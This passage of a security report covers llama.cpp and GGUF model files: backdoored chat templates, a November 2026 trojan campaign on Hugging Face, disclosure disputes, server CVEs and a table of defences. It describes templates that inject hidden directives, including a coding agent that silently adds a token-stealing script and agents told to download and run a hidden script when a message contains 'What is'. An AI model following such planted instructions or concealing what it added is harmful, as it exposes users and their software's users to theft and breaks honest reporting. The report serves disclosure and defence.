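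Fogel and colleagues also altered the template of a model that runs OpenHands, a coding agent. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent did the work but also added a script from the researchers' server to the page, without mentioning it. When someone opened the application, the script stole a login token for the development environment from their browser. The attack therefore affected people who used the software the model wrote, as well as the person who downloaded the model.

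The paper slightly overstates its results when it claims that the attack bypasses every defence tested. On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents, one defence cut the attack's success rate against a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it was useless in practice because the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks. The other defences barely helped because they scan for malicious text in tool descriptions or retrieved documents, while the template puts its instruction in the system message.

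Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded. The scanners look for known malware and unsafe Python objects, while the template is plain text that uses only standard features. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

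### The attacks of November 2026

The five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face came from two accounts, and both accounts used the chat template. The models did not rely on a parser flaw or an escape from Jinja2's sandbox, so keeping the program fully updated did not protect against them.

An account called Mir2k published the two models in the campaign that hid a Windows trojan after the weights. In the first file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the second, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program. The altered template contained an instruction to begin every answer with the command that unpacked the trojan. Unlike GGUF loaders, the loader for safetensors, another common model format, rejects a file if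 its tensors don't fill it exactly.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Copies made before the replacement contain the trojan but not the instruction that leads the user to start it.

The other account, timdedid, published three models aimed at agents. If the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This trigger would fire in almost any conversation, whereas Fogel and colleagues had chosen phrases that would fit a particular kind of victim. The attack depended on the model following the directive and on the agent having permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so nobody has established what it did.

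Düzgün's headline turns the 2,428 downloads into more than 2,400 victims, although the article itself notes that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That same day, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available in Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick did not download the model, but the model's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matched the malicious file's.

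## How were the flaws reported and fixed, and what protects users now?

The developers fixed the 2024 flaws within days of learning about them. By 2026 they had narrowed their definition of a vulnerability. Researchers at Cyera published ten findings, five of which were still unfixed two months before publication. The 2026 flaws with the highest severity scores mostly affect people who run llama.cpp as a network server, and matter much less to someone who only loads models on a laptop.

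### The disclosures of 2024

Archibald, at Databricks, reported the parser flaws to GGML's developers on 23 January 2024, requested CVEs on 25 January and reviewed the fixes on 28 January. The developers merged the patches on 29 January. Talos first contacted them that same day and got no reply, according to Talos' *CVE-2024-21825*. This probably did little harm, since the patch was already out. Talos confirmed the fix and waited until 26 February to publish, which gave users four weeks to update. Four of the bugs have two CVE numbers each, probably because Databricks had requested its CVEs before Talos contacted the developers.

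Users of llama-cpp-python had no time to update before the template flaw was disclosed. The CVE Program lists CVE-2024-34359 as reserved on 2 May 2024, so Peng had presumably reported the flaw by then. The fix and the advisory both appeared on 10 May. The advisory included a working malicious template, so anyone who didn't update at once was exposed to a published attack. Checkmarx and the trade press publicised the flaw later that month.

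In June 2026 the same flaw appeared in the Python advisory database as PYSEC-2026-392. OSV lists it with the same title, description and affected versions as the original, and it needs no new fix.

### How the security policy narrowed

The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp ask researchers to report flaws privately and to wait at least 90 days before publishing. This request appears in both copies of the security policy that Debian, a Linux distribution, archived with builds 7593 and 8064, but the rest of the policy changed considerably between the two.

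| Subject | Build 7593 | Build 8064 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Allowed for finding flaws and writing reports, if the researcher discloses it and checks the report by hand | Allowed only as an aid, with no reports written wholly by AI |
| Proof of concept | No requirement | Researchers must supply a working one |
| Code covered | No list | The core library, GGML, the Python GGUF tools and parts of the server |
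| Bugs that only make the server unavailable | No exclusion | Excluded |

A llama.cpp developer, ngxson (2026), proposed the narrower scope in *security: narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability*, which the project merged on 11 January 2026. A second change that day specified which parts of the server to exclude. In the discussion, ngxson argued that the server's security programme should cover only servers on a public network. Some newer features were meant for private use, much like a desktop application, and ngxson wanted to prevent reports that treated problems in them as vulnerabilities. Gerganov approved. The developer who merged the first change called it urgent but gave no reason.

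ngxson named a server flaw, now known as CVE-2026-21869, as an example of what remained in scope. According to Debian's *Bug#1125060* (2026), a negative number in a request could make the server write outside its memory. The advisory came out before a fix existed, so the maintainers were already dealing with a serious public bug when they narrowed the policy.

They were probably also receiving many poor reports. In April 2026, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, told other open-source developers of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Requiring a proof of concept is a sensible filter, because a file that crashes the program is much quicker to check than a long, plausible description. But it can't stop people from publishing issues without going through the project, as happened with the six AI-found issues posted to Openwall's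 public mailing list in May.

The list of covered code also omits the `common` folder, which contains llama.cpp's own template engine, even though that engine processes text from strangers' model files. Under the policy, researchers should report bugs there as ordinary public issues. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) notes that someone had reported the malformed-template crash of August 2026 this way and that the project had not responded.

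### Are flaws in loading an untrusted model vulnerabilities?

The maintainers tell users to run untrusted models only in isolation. This advice appears in a part of their security policy covering topics they do not consider vulnerabilities. Read literally, this would make users responsible for dealing with a malicious GGUF file, even if it corrupted the parser's memory.

The maintainers of llama.cpp most likely treat bugs in the model loader as theirs to fix, but leave users to deal with what a model does once it is running. The security policy would be clearer if it said so. Its list of covered code includes GGML, which contains the GGUF parser. In March 2026, GitHub also published CVEs for two flaws that attackers could exploit with crafted GGUF files. One was fixed in build b7824 and the other in b8146, and Intruder lists GitHub's advisory service as the source for both.

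It is also unclear whether the policy excludes parser crashes. Its exclusion for bugs that only make a program unavailable is listed under the server, so it may not apply to a bug that lets a GGUF file crash the loader.

Both flaws have a CVSS score of 7.8, while Talos gave similar parser flaws 8.8 in 2024. The one-point difference comes entirely from the attack vector rating, so it doesn't show that the newer flaws are milder. GitHub rated the attack as local because the victim opens a file on their own machine, and Talos rated it as a network attack because the file can arrive by download.

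### Cyera's dispute with the maintainers

Tokarev and Itach, who work at Cyera, first reported a flaw to llama.cpp on 13 July 2025. The flaw was an unchecked multiplication in a function that prepares batches of text for the model. The maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026. Tokarev and Itach had asked MITRE for CVEs in October 2025 and followed up for months, but never received any.

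On 7 January, Tokarev and Itach reported flaws in llama.cpp's sample code for Android apps, and the maintainers closed the reports the same day. In this case the maintainers had a reason, since they had replaced the code three weeks earlier. But other developers had already copied the old sample into their own apps, and those copies remained vulnerable. Tokarev and Itach also consider the replacement only partly fixed, because other code in the same app could still trigger a similar conflict.

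Tokarev and Itach reported a flaw in llama-server, the program that lets other software use a model over HTTP, in about April 2026. The maintainers closed the report without a fix in about May. The two then went to VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs, which reserved ten CVEs for their findings. On 1 June they tested build b9445 and found that five of the ten flaws were still unpatched. They published their findings in August alongside a talk at the DEF CON security conference, and included their own patches for those five.

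The maintainers do not seem to have publicly explained why they closed the batch and server reports. A charitable explanation for the batch report is that the dangerous number comes from the program calling the library, so an attacker needs an application that passes on unchecked input. This explanation doesn't apply to the server flaw. The policy covers memory corruption in the server, and ngxson had named public servers as the case the policy should protect.

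In the server flaw, CVE-2026-43631, the program uses memory after releasing it. An optional setting makes llama-server unload its model after a period of inactivity. If a request arrives just before the model unloads, the server can check that the model is loaded, release its lock, and then look up the vocabulary after another part of the program has freed it. An attacker who has meanwhile filled that memory can control what the server reads. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail*, six other types of request have a related flaw because they use the vocabulary without waiting in the server's normal queue.

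Tokarev and Itach got their own data into the freed memory in about one of every 100 attempts. They did not go on to run code, which would have required further work, including getting past the random placement of programs in memory. CVE Program's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) nevertheless describes the flaw as allowing arbitrary code execution, which they had not demonstrated. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* stresses that the time window is narrow. The setting is also optional, so many servers were never exposed. Still, a 1% success rate is enough for an attacker who can send requests all day.

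Their Android exploit was more complete. It ran code with the app's privileges, but only if the app released its model while another task was still using it.

The patch status is partly unclear. The developers fixed at least one of the ten, a leak of memory addresses into server logs, in build b8487, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists the status of Debian's current package for the server flaw as "undetermined". The CVE Program lists builds b7492 to b9060 as affected by that flaw, but b9060 was just the latest build when VulnCheck described it. Tokarev and Itach still found the flaw in b9445, so a scanner that relies on this range could wrongly report a vulnerable server as safe.

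Other researchers have used intermediaries. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists a flaw that Nicholas Zubrisky of TrendAI Research reported on 22 May, with a fix deadline of 19 September. That allows 120 days, a month longer than the maintainers request.

### Flaws that attackers reach over a network

Attackers can exploit the most serious flaws of 2026 by sending requests to a running server, without anyone having to open a malicious model file. Several of these flaws are in the RPC server, an optional program that lets machines run one model together. It has no login, so anyone who can connect to it can give it instructions.

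| CVE | Program | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34159 | RPC server | Runs the attacker's code | b8492 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | RPC server | Runs the attacker's code | b8585 |
| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | llama-server with idle unloading on | Crashes, or possibly runs code | No confirmed fix |
| CVE-2026-137057 | llama-server | Hangs and runs out of memory | b12604 |
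| CVE-2026-137567 | RPC server | Crashes or runs the attacker's code | b12658 |

Two of the RPC flaws occur because a zero value makes the server skip checks. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the server skipped all its bounds checks if one field in a request was zero. In CVE-2026-137567, the server skips a check if the destination of a copy has zero elements, and can then write to memory that the attacker chooses. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a different mistake, in which the server repeats a stored calculation after releasing memory that the calculation needs.

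The developers released the fix for CVE-2026-137567 on 24 November 2026, and VulnCheck disclosed the flaw two days later. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a CVSS score of 9.8 and calls the flaw the third critical one in the RPC server in about five weeks. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives a score of 9.3 under a newer version of CVSS. Neither source found any sign that attackers had used the flaw. It affects only people who have started the RPC server, which the project's documentation had long described as "fragile and insecure".

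GitHub automatically closed at least one RPC report because nobody had responded to it. The report, described in Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), concerned values that the server still did not check after the fix for CVE-2026-34159.

A flaw in the old Android code that does require a malicious model file looks minor by comparison. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-70639 llama.cpp* (2026) rates it as medium because the file makes the app stop working.

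### What each protection stops and misses

No single measure covers model files, chat templates and servers.

| Protection | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Updating every copy of the engine | Flaws that the developers have fixed | Unfixed flaws and hidden instructions in templates |
| Isolating the whole process | Malicious code reaching the user's files and passwords | Wrong answers, and misuse of anything the process is allowed to reach |
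| Checking the file's hash | Changes to a file after someone has approved it | A file that was malicious when they approved it |
| Choosing known publishers | Many malicious uploads by strangers | Impostors and stolen accounts |
| Reviewing the chat template | Visible hidden instructions and template attacks | Parser attacks and malware elsewhere in the file |
| Scanning the file | Known malware and recognisable tricks | New tricks |
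| Keeping servers off open networks | Attacks by outsiders on llama-server and the RPC server | Malicious model files and attackers already inside the network |

**Updating.** llama.cpp build b12658 or later includes every confirmed fix in the table of network flaws, but updating llama.cpp does not update the copies inside other programs. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* shows that the distribution had to fix one parser flaw separately in its ggml and llama.cpp packages. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) therefore advises organisations to first find every application that contains llama.cpp. Users of llama-cpp-python also need Jinja2 3.1.6 or later, which they may have to install separately.

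New versions can introduce new flaws. CVE-2026-137567 first appeared in build b11450, and the idle-unloading flaw dates from December 2025, when that feature was added. Updating is still probably safer than keeping an old version, because attackers can study the published descriptions of old flaws.

**Isolation** is the only measure in the table that limits the damage from an undiscovered parser flaw. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires a sandbox around models that process complex untrusted data, for the same reason that other code in memory-unsafe languages needs one. A container or virtual machine helps most if it can read the model but can't reach the internet, the user's documents or any login keys. An agent often needs some of that access, and a hidden instruction in a template can make the agent misuse whatever access it has.

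A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. If the hash comes from the same page as the download, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. Users are better protected if they record a file's hash after checking the file, and refuse later versions until someone has checked those too. This practice would have caught the Mir2k account's switch to malicious templates, although the files already contained a trojan before the switch.

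Chromium's developers consider a model as safe as Chrome's other code if they can verify its source, for example because Chrome's own update system delivered it. A familiar name on a model-sharing site is much weaker evidence. The safest source is usually the company that trained the model, if it publishes GGUF files through an account linked from its own website.

Comparing a model file's template with the original developer's is easier than reading it line by line, but a difference doesn't prove an attack, because volunteers also correct mistakes in templates. Users can avoid the comparison by telling the engine to use a trusted template instead of the file's.

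General malware scanners have missed altered templates. Düzgün's GGUF Radar looks specifically for malicious GGUF files and rebuilds clean copies. Düzgün has also published detection rules for the November campaigns. A clean result is useful, but attackers can also test their files against the tool.

The policy tells users not to run llama-server or the RPC server on an untrusted network. If llama-server must be available to others, Tokarev and Itach recommend putting it behind a gateway that checks each user's identity and leaving idle unloading off until a fix is confirmed. They also warn against restoring saved sessions that an untrusted person could have changed. A firewall at the edge of a company's network is not enough to protect the RPC server, because an attacker who has taken over any machine inside the network can connect to it directly.
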